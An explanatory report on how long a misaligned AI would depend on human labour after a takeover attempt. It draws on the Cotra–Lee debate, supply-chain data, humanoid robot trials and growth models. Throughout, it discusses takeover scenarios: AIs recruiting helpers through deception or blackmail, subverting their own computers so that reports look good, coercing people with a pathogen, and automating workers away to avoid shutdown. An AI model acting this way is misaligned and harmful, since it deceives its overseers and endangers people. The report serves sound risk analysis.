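# How long a misaligned AI would need human workers and helpers, and whether people could use that time

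## Why a misaligned AI would first need human help

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on machines that people build, power and repair. AI safety researchers have long worried that an AI system might one day act against people and take control of the world from them. At first, such a system would depend on the people it was acting against. It is an open question how long it would need them and whether they could use that time to gain anything lasting.

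A misaligned AI is an AI system, or many copies of one, pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. The term does not imply hatred. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a system with neither consciousness nor hostility could still cause a catastrophe, for instance because its designers specified its objective badly. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines misaligned AIs more narrowly, as AIs that go egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other group of humans controls. The last condition matters here because an AI working for a government already has that government's engineers and miners to support it, and any bargaining over their work is between people.

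### What software needs from people

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. It does nothing until chips run it, and the chips need electricity and a building. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, distinguishes the physical work an AI population would need to stay on from the work it would need to grow. To stay on, it would have to maintain power stations and data centres and eventually replace them. To grow, it could at first make its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once it could gain no more that way, it would need more hardware. That means mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and putting up new buildings and power sources. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* adds that this production also depends on refined silicon, machine tools and dies for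 chip factories, materials for robot parts, and roads and bridges for transport.

People still do an essential part of this work. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, gives farming as an example. Modern yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because nobody would run the tractors. Cotra holds that every major sector of the economy likewise depends completely on people, even if it is heavily mechanised.

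Nobody seems to know how many people the AI industry needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people keep today's AIs running, and Lee agreed. Lee's examples suggest why the number is so large. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, climb a telephone pole, or squeeze through a crawl space to connect a fibre, and a robot that does 99% of the job still needs a person on the spot for the rest. Some of the work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers have but manuals don't contain. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

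In January 2026 Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" to mark the end of this dependence. It means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry that sustain them, that could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died. Whether AIs meet this definition depends on what machines are already in place as well as on what the AIs can do. An AI clever enough to run a power station through robots is not self-sufficient while people still run the stations and nobody has built the robots.

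### Where the question came from

Interest in an AI's human helpers owes much to a comparison with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2020, pointed out that Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and attacked the Aztec capital two years later with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with a modest edge can win through diplomacy, so an AI might advise one human faction against another and end up ruling both. The Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and took the whole region. The researcher Carl Shulman used the same case in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, noting that locals made up most of the conquering army and that the Spanish gradually subjugated them too.

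An AI's need for allies would also be temporary, and might end more completely. Patel observed that a conqueror has a reason to keep people alive because much of a colony's value lies in its population, and that an AI might have no such reason. But the Mexican record is less bleak than "subjugated" suggests. Tlaxcala, the city that sheltered Cortés, asked the Spanish crown for privileges in return for its service, and a collection of royal concessions in the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* shows that it got some and spent centuries defending them. Daniel Ocon, in *La República de Los Indios*, argues that Tlaxcalan leaders preserved their autonomy partly by appealing to various colonial authorities. *Cortés, AI risk, and the dynamics of competing conquerors* takes the allies' gains as a hint that AIs might keep promises for the sake of their reputation. However, the helpers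 of a victorious AI might have no equivalent of the authorities Tlaxcala appealed to.

### The argument that leverage runs out

Two terms make the pessimistic reply easier to examine. Collaborators are the people whose work or permission the AI needs, whether or not they know whom they are helping. Leverage is what they can obtain by threatening to withhold that work or permission. It depends on how much damage a refusal would do and on how quickly the AI could replace the people refusing. The argument then goes:

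1. A misaligned AI would at first need people in order to keep running and to grow.
2. Robots and automated industry could in time do everything those people do.
3. The AI would push for that replacement.
4. Collaborators have leverage only while the AI needs them.
5. So their leverage ends when machines can do the work.

The AI's initial need for people is the least disputed step, and the one for which observing industry gives the most direct evidence. Moving into space would not quickly end that need. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers an AI that builds machine-run industry away from Earth, and even that project would depend on Earth's factories, energy and capital equipment for most of the build-up. A more serious exception is what Shulman calls a seed, a compact set of flexible manufacturing equipment that can make parts faster than its own wear out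 and so regrow an industrial base. With a seed, an AI would need far less than today's economy. Shulman calls it a very extreme technological demand, and nothing like it exists.

Forecasters disagree mainly about whether and when robots could do the rest of the work. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Growth models are relevant to this question mainly through the robot doubling time, which is how long it takes for the number of working robots to double.

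A misaligned AI would have a reason to replace its human workers, because they could shut it down by walking out. *Precedents for the unprecedented* makes the usual argument that a system built to cure cancer and a system built to compute digits of pi would both need computation, energy and physical security, so both would benefit if nobody could shut them down. The AI's goals may hardly matter, however, because companies would themselves push for much of this automation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AIs that design robots and manage the human workers who build them, in a world where automating manual labour would be enormously profitable. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed.

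*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily. If takeover would be hard, the AI faces a less clear-cut trade-off, and rushing to replace human workers with robots might expose it. Scenario studies work through such choices. Policy proposals are also relevant, because governments could slow the replacement, whoever is pushing for it.

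People's leverage seems to depend, almost by definition, on being needed. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that once AI generates all the wealth, people have no leverage to ensure that anyone treats them well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this could happen without a seizure of power, as people control a shrinking share of resources and markets stop making resource-intensive goods for them.

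But human helpers could lose their leverage long before an AI stops needing them. Helpers who think they are working for an ordinary company have nothing to threaten the AI with. In the case Shulman treats as central, AIs have already subverted the computers they run on, the reports all look good, and the world's supply chains keep building what the AIs need. An AI's need for some people also gives little power to any one of them. Cotra notes that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. A strike by everyone else would then achieve very little. Trials in which AIs employ people are relevant because they show who takes the work and whether they notice who is paying.

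People without leverage might still survive, but they would depend on the AIs' mercy and couldn't insist on it. Redwood Research's notes, which their author calls very speculative, estimate that keeping humans alive through an AI-run industrial expansion would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so the AIs might do it even if they were only slightly inclined to. The same notes put expected deaths after a takeover at around half of everyone now living.

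Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish when people would lose their leverage. People also would not necessarily lose what they had already obtained, since a wage settlement can outlast the strike that won it. Whether they could keep it depends on the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep its promise later. Bargaining theory and labour history are the places to look for an answer.

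### Seizing control, keeping it and surviving alone

An AI might acquire three abilities years apart: seizing control, holding control while it still needs human workers, and surviving without people. Discussions of AI takeover often treat these as one. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that principle applies to each of these abilities.

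An AI might be able to seize control with very little physical equipment of its own. In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky roughly estimates how many AIs there could be. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year. These AIs would have no bodies, but Karnofsky expects that they could still make money, break into computers, and recruit people through deception, blackmail or genuine promises of better treatment later. Those people could rent servers and buy property where the AIs would be safe from shutdown.

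In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee doubts that intelligence alone would let a rogue AI take power, because it would start with a massive material disadvantage against governments and large companies. The physicists of the Manhattan Project helped build the atomic bomb, but none of them ended up with much political power, because the state controlled the resources that the work required. If Lee is right, an AI might have to build a large industrial base before it could seize anything, and its dependence on human help would then protect everybody, including people who never worked for it.

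Every human ruler has held control while still needing workers, and Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did key physical tasks. Shulman suggests one way an AI could do this, by releasing a lethal pathogen and giving the countermeasure only to those who surrender. People might work wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them, step by step, what to do. Lee thinks a society could run like that a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, but hopes that people would refuse.

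If AIs killed everyone during this stage, they would stop running too, because the power stations would fail with nobody to repair them and no new chips would arrive. Redwood Research's notes likewise mention that sparing people might help an AI "retain human allies for some transitional period". But the AI's need for human help would protect only the workers it relies on and the people who feed and supply them.

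Self-sufficiency removes that protection, but it may not remove all of people's leverage at once. Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation in any sector. At *adequacy*, machines can just barely produce something without people, but losing the people would still be a catastrophic blow to output. At *parity*, losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. A barely self-sufficient AI would be near adequacy in producing AI. It could survive a general strike but still lose most of its output, which would matter a great deal if it had rivals. People could therefore still threaten to slow an AI's growth until supremacy, even after they could no longer threaten its survival.

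People helping a misaligned AI might not be able to tell how much it still needed them. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research and development, many robots are at work, and people still do some tasks, but nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

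## Observation of industry: where AI still depends on human labour

People's leverage over a misaligned AI would depend first on how much of its work they do today. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said she wanted a detailed map of AI production, showing the number of people, machines and power plants behind a population of millions of AIs. She also wanted to know how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs", and to track that number from year to year.

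*Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive atlas by GLOBAÏA, traces parts of the AI supply chain through 13 countries and more than 60 companies, from quartz deposits to cables on the ocean floor. A companion map marks 394 sites, including 161 chip factories. Workers are harder to count than sites, and any headcount for the whole chain is still a guess.

It is also hard to know how long each link would keep working without its people, because no one has tested, for example, how long a power grid runs with no staff. Estimates of failure times are inferred from how the equipment works, and they could be several times too long or too short.

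### The supply chain, link by link

The buildings where AIs run employ few people. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright's *New evidence on data center employment effects*, published by Brookings, compared US labour markets that got a large data centre with ones where a company announced a data centre and then cancelled it, using data on about 1,500 facilities and 52 cancelled projects. A typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Even if each of the 1,500 facilities supported 200 jobs, the total would be 300,000, or around 1% of the tens of millions of people who Cotra guesses keep today's AIs running. This crude estimate leaves out the rest of the world and includes data centres that do little AI work. Still, if her guess is anywhere near right, most of the human labour that AIs depend on is further up the supply chain.

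Some data-centre staff don't need to be in the building. According to the workforce data company Revelio Labs, the big cloud companies employ mostly engineers, who can work remotely, while companies that rent out data-centre space rely much more on staff at the site. A capable AI could presumably take over the remote work first. That would leave the technicians who swap failed servers, repair the cooling and look after backup power. Without them, a data centre would probably decline over weeks or months, because software can move work away from a failed server. But a failed pump could stop a whole hall much sooner.

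Adding computing capacity also requires workers to build data centres. Chmura, which analyses local labour markets, cites an estimate of 0.7 to 2.0 construction workers per megawatt at the peak of a project, with each building taking 18 to 36 months. A 100-megawatt building would need 70 to 200 workers at its peak. If they walked out, the AIs already running would be unaffected, but there would be no new space for more chips.

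Employers would struggle to replace these workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can't be vibe-coded away*, reports that the AI build-out has too few electricians, line workers and other tradespeople. The consultancy Deloitte found that data centres' job postings for electrical technicians had risen by more than 180%. Of the data-centre executives it surveyed in 2025, 63% said a shortage of skilled labour was their main obstacle in hiring.

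The power grid would probably fail soonest. Supply has to match demand at every second. Automatic controls do most of that balancing, while people plan which power stations run, keep fuel arriving and repair what breaks. With nobody at work, the grid might last hours or a few days, until a fault occurred that the controls couldn't clear. Data centres have backup generators, but these typically hold a few days' fuel at most. Lee argued earlier on Understanding AI that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to repair overhead power lines or underground cables.

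Grid workers therefore have leverage that works quickly. They could do enormous damage, and an AI could not easily replace them. However, they could hardly use this leverage against an AI alone, because the same grid supplies hospitals and water pumps. On-site power might change that, because a small crew at a data centre could shut off the AI's power without shutting off a city's. Deloitte found that data centres' postings for power plant operators rose by just over 56%, partly because the centres need people to manage their own power equipment.

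An AI would need chip factories much more to grow than to survive, so factory engineers could stop it from multiplying long before they could stop it from running. Lee expects that machines already do most of the routine work in these factories. People are there largely because the machines sometimes need fixing, at any hour, by someone who knows that particular machine. If those people left, output would probably fall within days as faults built up, but the chips already in data centres would go on working, most of them for years.

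Chip factories also depend on the companies that make their equipment. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners print the finest circuit patterns on chips, and GLOBAÏA notes that every one comes from the Dutch town of Veldhoven. If the town's engineers stopped work, existing scanners could probably run for months on spare parts and whatever maintenance the chip factories could manage themselves, but nobody could equip a new advanced factory. Few groups of workers have as much control over the long-run growth of AI, though their refusal to work would take longer to have an effect than most workers' would.

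A miners' strike would probably take the longest to have an effect. Data centres could come to use about 2% of the world's copper and silicon, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), so an AI able to outbid other buyers could rely on stocks and scrap for a long time after most mines closed. Gallium would run short earlier, because data centres could account for more than a tenth of total demand. Refining is also a narrower bottleneck than mining, since China refines 80% to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths.

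Recent trade disputes provide a weak test of this. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and has added curbs on tungsten, indium and other metals since late 2024. Prices for many of these metals spiked, and importing regions turned to recycling and new suppliers, but the AI build-out continued. A partial restriction is much milder than a complete stoppage, but the episode is consistent with a failure time of months or years. It also suggests that an official who can refuse an export licence may have more leverage than a miner.

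AI can run without robots for now, but it would need them to become self-sufficient, and people still design and repair robots and build the factories that make them. Understanding AI's discussion of Lee's argument adds that in most of the developed world a large factory needs a permit, the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive, and workers hired to build something dangerous will notice and may report it. A misaligned AI that hid behind an ordinary robot company would avoid much of this suspicion but would still need the permit.

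### What robots do for pay in late 2026

More than five million industrial robots now work in factories, a record, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). The typical one is an arm that stays in one place and repeats one job, while people bring it parts and repair it. An AI would need general-purpose robots to replace those people, and humanoids are the kind that gets the most press coverage.

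Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), but few went into industry. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (Yang, 2026) gives the market research firm Counterpoint's breakdown, by use, of the first half's shipments, which totalled a little over 22,000. Over 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and about 19% to guiding visitors and serving in shops. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots worldwide.

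One of the better-documented factory jobs was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where two humanoid robots from the Californian company Figure worked for 11 months (Assembly Magazine, 2025). They took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where a conventional robot arm welded them. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. They had to load three parts in each 84-second cycle, to within 5 millimetres. Figure also aimed for more than 99% of cycles to be correct, and for each shift to pass without a human pausing or resetting a robot.

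Figure published those last two targets without the results, but its totals allow a rough check on speed. Ninety thousand parts in 1,250 hours is three parts every 150 seconds, much slower than the required pace, though the robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line. The company reports few hardware failures and says the forearm, which has to fit a lot of moving equipment into a small space and get rid of the heat, failed most often. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03. BMW's next step is to have that model put parts in order for assembly, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*.

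A theme park in southern China gives a better idea of how much human help a large group of these robots needs. *给机器人算“绩效”* (Hu, 2026) describes more than 300 humanoids and robot dogs there from AGIBOT, the largest humanoid maker by shipments. They started work in late September 2026, performing, guiding visitors and selling things at over 100 spots. At first each robot had its own minder. Later one person could manage three robots, and AGIBOT hoped to reach one person for every ten by the end of the year. Staff deal with flat batteries, breakages and new routines. They also had to allow for children hugging the robots, which the company hadn't planned for.

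AGIBOT has a measure meant to count only the useful work robots do. It multiplies the number of robots on the job by the hours they work without human control and by their output relative to a person's. Robots in storage and hours of remote control therefore add nothing to the total. Peng Zhihui, the company's co-founder, told reporters that customers would never buy robots in bulk if each one needed a human minder.

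Other announcements are still plans or demonstrations. The logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Figure kept one of its Figure 03 robots walking on a treadmill for nine days, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). The robot took 1.2 million steps, about as many as Figure estimates for the whole BMW deployment. But it was attached to a power cable and carried nothing, so the test shows little about how long its hands would last.

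Robot joints wear out with repeated bending. The start-up Reflex Robotics is aiming for joints that survive 20 million bends, according to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a summary of an article in The Economist. At one bend every two seconds, such a joint would last about 11,000 hours, which is roughly five years of full-time human working hours, or a little over 15 months if the robot never stopped. The target covers only the joints, not the rest of the robot.

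### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee debate how soon this dependence on human labour could end. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and she wrote in a January 2026 essay that it might happen within five. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

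Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software work in parallel, as they are already trying to do, while AIs become much more intelligent in general. Lee argues mainly from what he has seen as a reporter. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but they will still take years to spread. Once somebody has built a humanoid prototype with all of a person's abilities, Lee would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies.

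Cotra and Lee agree about more than you would expect from their forecasts. Cotra asked whether they should extrapolate the trend if robots already had bodies as good as human ones and production doubled every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once such a trend is under way. But he doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough to have started one, and he doubts that repairability improves as predictably as cost. He said that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

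Lee also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. According to Yang, shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, so part of Lee's test has arguably been met. But Lee was also watching what the robots can do, what they cost and how easily people can repair them, and the theme park and the BMW pilot are much weaker evidence on those points.

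Robotics engineers seem closer to Lee. According to Nautilus, thousands of them attended a conference in China that held a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050, and the vast majority voted no before the debate started. The vote was not a proper survey, and it was about most workers in the whole economy, while an AI that only had to sustain itself might need to automate much less. Even so, anyone forecasting self-sufficiency by 2036 has to explain why so many people who build robots expect much slower progress.

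Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, is even more negative. The Deccan Herald quotes him as expecting that a lot of money will disappear into today's humanoid robots over the next 15 years, and that people will then conveniently forget them. Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher, replied that he disagreed.

### Weak brains or weak bodies

Cotra asked whether humanoid robots aren't yet very useful because of their hardware or because of the AI that controls them. She leans towards the AI. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful almost at once, and how soon a misaligned AI could do without human workers would depend on how many robots had already been built. If hardware is the problem, even a very intelligent AI would still have to design new robots, test them and build factories for them, and human labour would be useful to it in the meantime.

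Figure's household trials support Cotra. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that, in 30 homes new to the robots, they completed 56% of trials of tasks such as folding towels and making beds. A version of the AI trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. If the hardware was the same in both cases, the difference came from training alone. But the robots still failed nearly half the time, and household tasks are much simpler than repairing a transformer.

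A training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, provides contrary evidence. Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) describes a dozen people in headsets steering humanoids through simple jobs such as sorting crates and packaging noodles. An experienced trainer gets about one usable movement from 50 attempts, and a novice may get one from 300. If the robots lacked only intelligence, human control should produce far better results.

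There are other explanations for the trainers' poor results. A headset and hand controllers convey only a little of what a person would feel, and a movement may have to be cleaner to serve as training data than to get a box onto a shelf. The executives and researchers Reuters interviewed mostly blamed the robots' limited intelligence. Tang Wenbin, head of the robotics venture Yuanli Lingji, had told an industry panel in March that a lot of what people see is "dancing disguised as working".

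Both explanations may apply to touch. Lee says that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, which the human hand judges with a huge number of touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised an argument from Brooks that robots lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so there is no touch data to train them on. Others reply that robots can use different senses, much as driverless cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes. Lee allows that imperfect hands might do for most tasks if robots were cheap and reliable. People could also make machines easier for such hands to operate, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

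Neither explanation seems sufficient alone. Figure's results suggest that robot software is improving faster than hardware, and Cotra is probably right that many robots can do more than their current software allows. But the forearm was the part that failed most often in Figure's robots at BMW, and Figure responded by redesigning the hardware.

### Repairs, know-how and the last 1%

Lee's most concrete reason for expecting a long wait is that robots need frequent repairs. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades if looked after, with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. No business will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn down.

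A misaligned AI might not care whether its robots were profitable. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between failures and another robot needs 10 hours to fix it. Repairs then take up about a tenth of the fleet's working time, which is a large but sustainable loss, provided that robots can do the repairs and make the spare parts. Robots would break faster than the fleet could fix them only if each repair took more working time than a robot provides between failures. Poor reliability is therefore a stronger barrier before an AI controls the economy than afterwards, because until then companies decide how many robots to buy, and they will buy few that break every week.

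Tacit knowledge may protect people for longer in chip making than in other industries. For example, one machine needs particular settings to avoid a particular problem, and only the people who run it know this. Lee's claim that restarting the industry without these people might take decades comes from a thought experiment, and nobody has tested it. Collier offered some indirect support, noting that discussions of bringing chip production to the United States always run into a lack of workers with the right training. Lee suspects that this know-how is the main bottleneck. If engineers find it hard to teach to each other, an AI may also find it hard to learn.

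Cotra replied that companies would train AIs on the work of those engineers because the results would be profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could do an unfamiliar task badly at first and then improve by trial and error. Lee questioned whether automation would be that profitable, asking if a factory would run much faster without its staff. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the dominant Taiwanese chipmaker, is preparing to produce, and that automation would make it easier to build more factories, even if each ran at the same speed. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable.

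The thought experiment also removes every engineer at once, which an AI that still needed them would have no reason to do. It could work beside them for years, recording what they did and asking why. Their knowledge would give them leverage only until the AI had learnt it. Factory owners might well collect the recordings first, for ordinary commercial reasons, and the engineers would have little idea that they were giving anything away.

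Lee's remaining objection is that the last 1% of physical work is scattered across the world. He expects companies to keep choosing specialised robots, which are cheaper and tougher than humanoids, and to hire a person to carry the parts over or unload the driverless lorry. A company could then expand enormously without ever replacing that person. In the BMW trial, a humanoid took over one of these leftover jobs from a person, loading metal for a welding robot five days a week. Figure's data don't show whether it could do so for years without people resetting it.

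Collier asked Cotra about the thousands of obscure components in the chain, where there is less money in automating any one of them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these jobs together. She argues that programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AIs trained on a very broad range of text learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. Physical work could follow the same pattern. The analogy is reasonable, but vast amounts of text already existed, while data on physical movement has to be produced, which is why the rows of robots in Liuzhou are there.

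Cotra also thinks AIs might skip humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee gives this less weight. He compares it with flight, where people have built aircraft that outdo birds in some respects but still can't build anything that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Living cells also repair themselves, and ordinary manufacturing has no equivalent. He thinks AIs would probably build such machines eventually, perhaps after decades. The disagreement is about how fast a superintelligence could invent things, and the robots of 2026 provide almost no evidence either way.

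### People with cameras and earpieces

An AI could stop needing skilled workers long before it could do without human labour. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone than full automation, an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces, working under AI direction. Lee agreed that this way of working could come long before full automation, but he rejected the figure of a thousand. Workers would have less leverage under this arrangement because the AI would have the knowledge and could replace anyone who refused with any other person able to do manual work.

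Machines already direct some human workers. One reader of Understanding AI pointed out that workers in an Amazon warehouse mostly pick and pack items as a machine directs, and would have no way to tell if a rogue AI had taken over the system. Repairing a chip-making machine is much harder to direct, because nobody can learn delicate manual work just by hearing it described.

Cotra and Lee disagree most sharply in their debate about how many human workers an AI would need. Cotra clarified that she imagined millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with only thousands of people doing odd jobs. Lee still thought this implausible. He first suggested tens of millions of people, then said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

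AGIBOT's theme park gives a rough idea of what Cotra's number would require. A fleet of three million robots would need a million minders at one for every three robots, or 300,000 at the company's target of one for every ten. With only 3,000 people, each would have to look after a thousand robots. Fewer minders might be enough in time, since a robot entertaining children may need closer watching than one in a factory, and the ratio improved threefold within weeks. But people would also be needed to reach broken cables and remote mines, and for now the evidence on that work favours Lee's larger numbers.

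If the number of human workers an AI needed did fall to a thousand, Lee doubts it would stay there for long. With so few workers to replace, the AI could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Robots far too unreliable to sell could then take the last few thousand jobs, leaving the people in them very little time to bargain.

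## Growth models: how fast robots could replace human workers

Even if a robot could do any human job, an AI would still need human workers until somebody had built millions of copies of it. Growth models estimate how long that would take, based on how quickly the number of robots could double. They assume that capable robots already exist, which the evidence from factories and theme parks doesn't yet support. Most estimates of the doubling time fall between a few months and a few years. Replacing tens of millions of people takes several doublings, and five doublings could take two and a half years if each took six months, or fifteen years if each took three years.

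### From earpieces to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, describes how industry might grow in three stages once AI can do most mental work.

The first stage would be AI-directed human labour, similar to the work with cameras and earpieces that Cotra and Lee discussed. The AI would also redesign factory processes and coordinate large projects. This needs better software but not better robots, so it could start early.

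Fully autonomous robot factories would come next, with robots doing all the physical work, including making more robots. The factories would reproduce as a group, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than each robot copying itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Small things are faster to build, and Forethought points out that bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms.

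A misaligned AI would therefore depend on people throughout the stage of AI-directed human labour and for part of the transition to robot factories. This dependence could last long after AIs had overtaken people intellectually. Forethought expects that even with a perfect humanoid design, it would take years before robots were produced in the millions. It also guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms take a year or less.

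Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise the physical output of human labour about tenfold. It gets this number by multiplying three guesses. Within a single firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good instructions might double each worker's output. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better planning might triple output again. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could also move into manual work, which might double the number of manual workers. The product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Forethought rounds to ten. *The industrial explosion*, a summary of the same argument, predicts this gain within a few years.

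Each guess is plausible, but the gains may not multiply. Top firms are productive partly because they have better machines, which workers can't get through an earpiece. In a highly automated chip factory, doubling the number of workers might add very little output.

Even a threefold gain would change human workers' bargaining power. Each worker would produce more, so the AI would lose more output in a general strike. But former office workers would want the same jobs, which would make it even easier to replace any one person who refused.

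### Two ways to get a doubling time of about a year

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought. Using two methods, Forethought estimates that the first doubling would take about a year once AIs could control robots as well as people control their bodies.

One method asks how long today's factories take to produce their own value in goods:

doubling time = value of the factories and machines ÷ value they add each year

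A factory worth $1 billion that adds $0.5 billion of value a year would take two years to add value equal to its own worth. (Forethought prints this fraction, capital divided by annual value added, upside down, but its examples use it correctly.) For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $5.4 billion of physical capital and $2.6 billion of value added, but both figures should be in trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official US data, gives manufacturing assets of $5,464 billion in 2022, and Opportimes (2026) gives value added of $2,650 billion from the Commerce Department. The error doesn't affect the result, because both figures are off by the same factor, and 5,464 ÷ 2,650 is 2.06 years. The 2023 figures give 2.02 years.

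Forethought then assumes that very capable AIs running the factories would cut this by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year. It expects the gains from round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of the human labour that the calculation leaves out.

American manufacturing is an imperfect stand-in for a robot industry. In CEIC's data, chemical companies own more than a quarter of the assets, while makers of vehicles and machinery, whose work is closest to building robots, own about an eighth. The calculation also leaves out mines and power stations, which would have to grow too if the expansion lasted. They generally need more capital for each dollar of output, so including them would probably lengthen the doubling time.

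The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought supposes that a robot could do three times as much work by running day and night, and that good direction from an AI would double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If a robot costs $100,000, it would earn that back in five months.

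Forethought considers five months too short. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of factories had to double every year, the price of each new robot would have to cover about ten times as much of that cost. Building a factory in weeks would also be extremely expensive and may not be possible. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years. Replacing paid engineers and managers with cheap AI might then halve it, bringing it back to about a year or less.

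Forethought gives this method less weight, and its result is sensitive to wages. Most humanoid robots come from China, where factory pay is much lower. At a third of the American wage, the simple payback time would be 15 months instead of five.

The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since both reach a year only by guessing how much AI would help. Forethought says "on the order of a year" in its main discussion, but its appendix concludes that early doublings would probably take a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar payback argument, with robots working about five times a person's weekly hours, and says that a doubling time measured in months "could well be on the table".

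### Factories, gears and wartime production

Prices can't show whether anyone could get the parts. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at factories and components instead. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The record for four-legged robots is more reliable, with about 81,000 made in 2025 and production doubling every ten months. Production of robot arms, a mature industry, doubles about every eight years.

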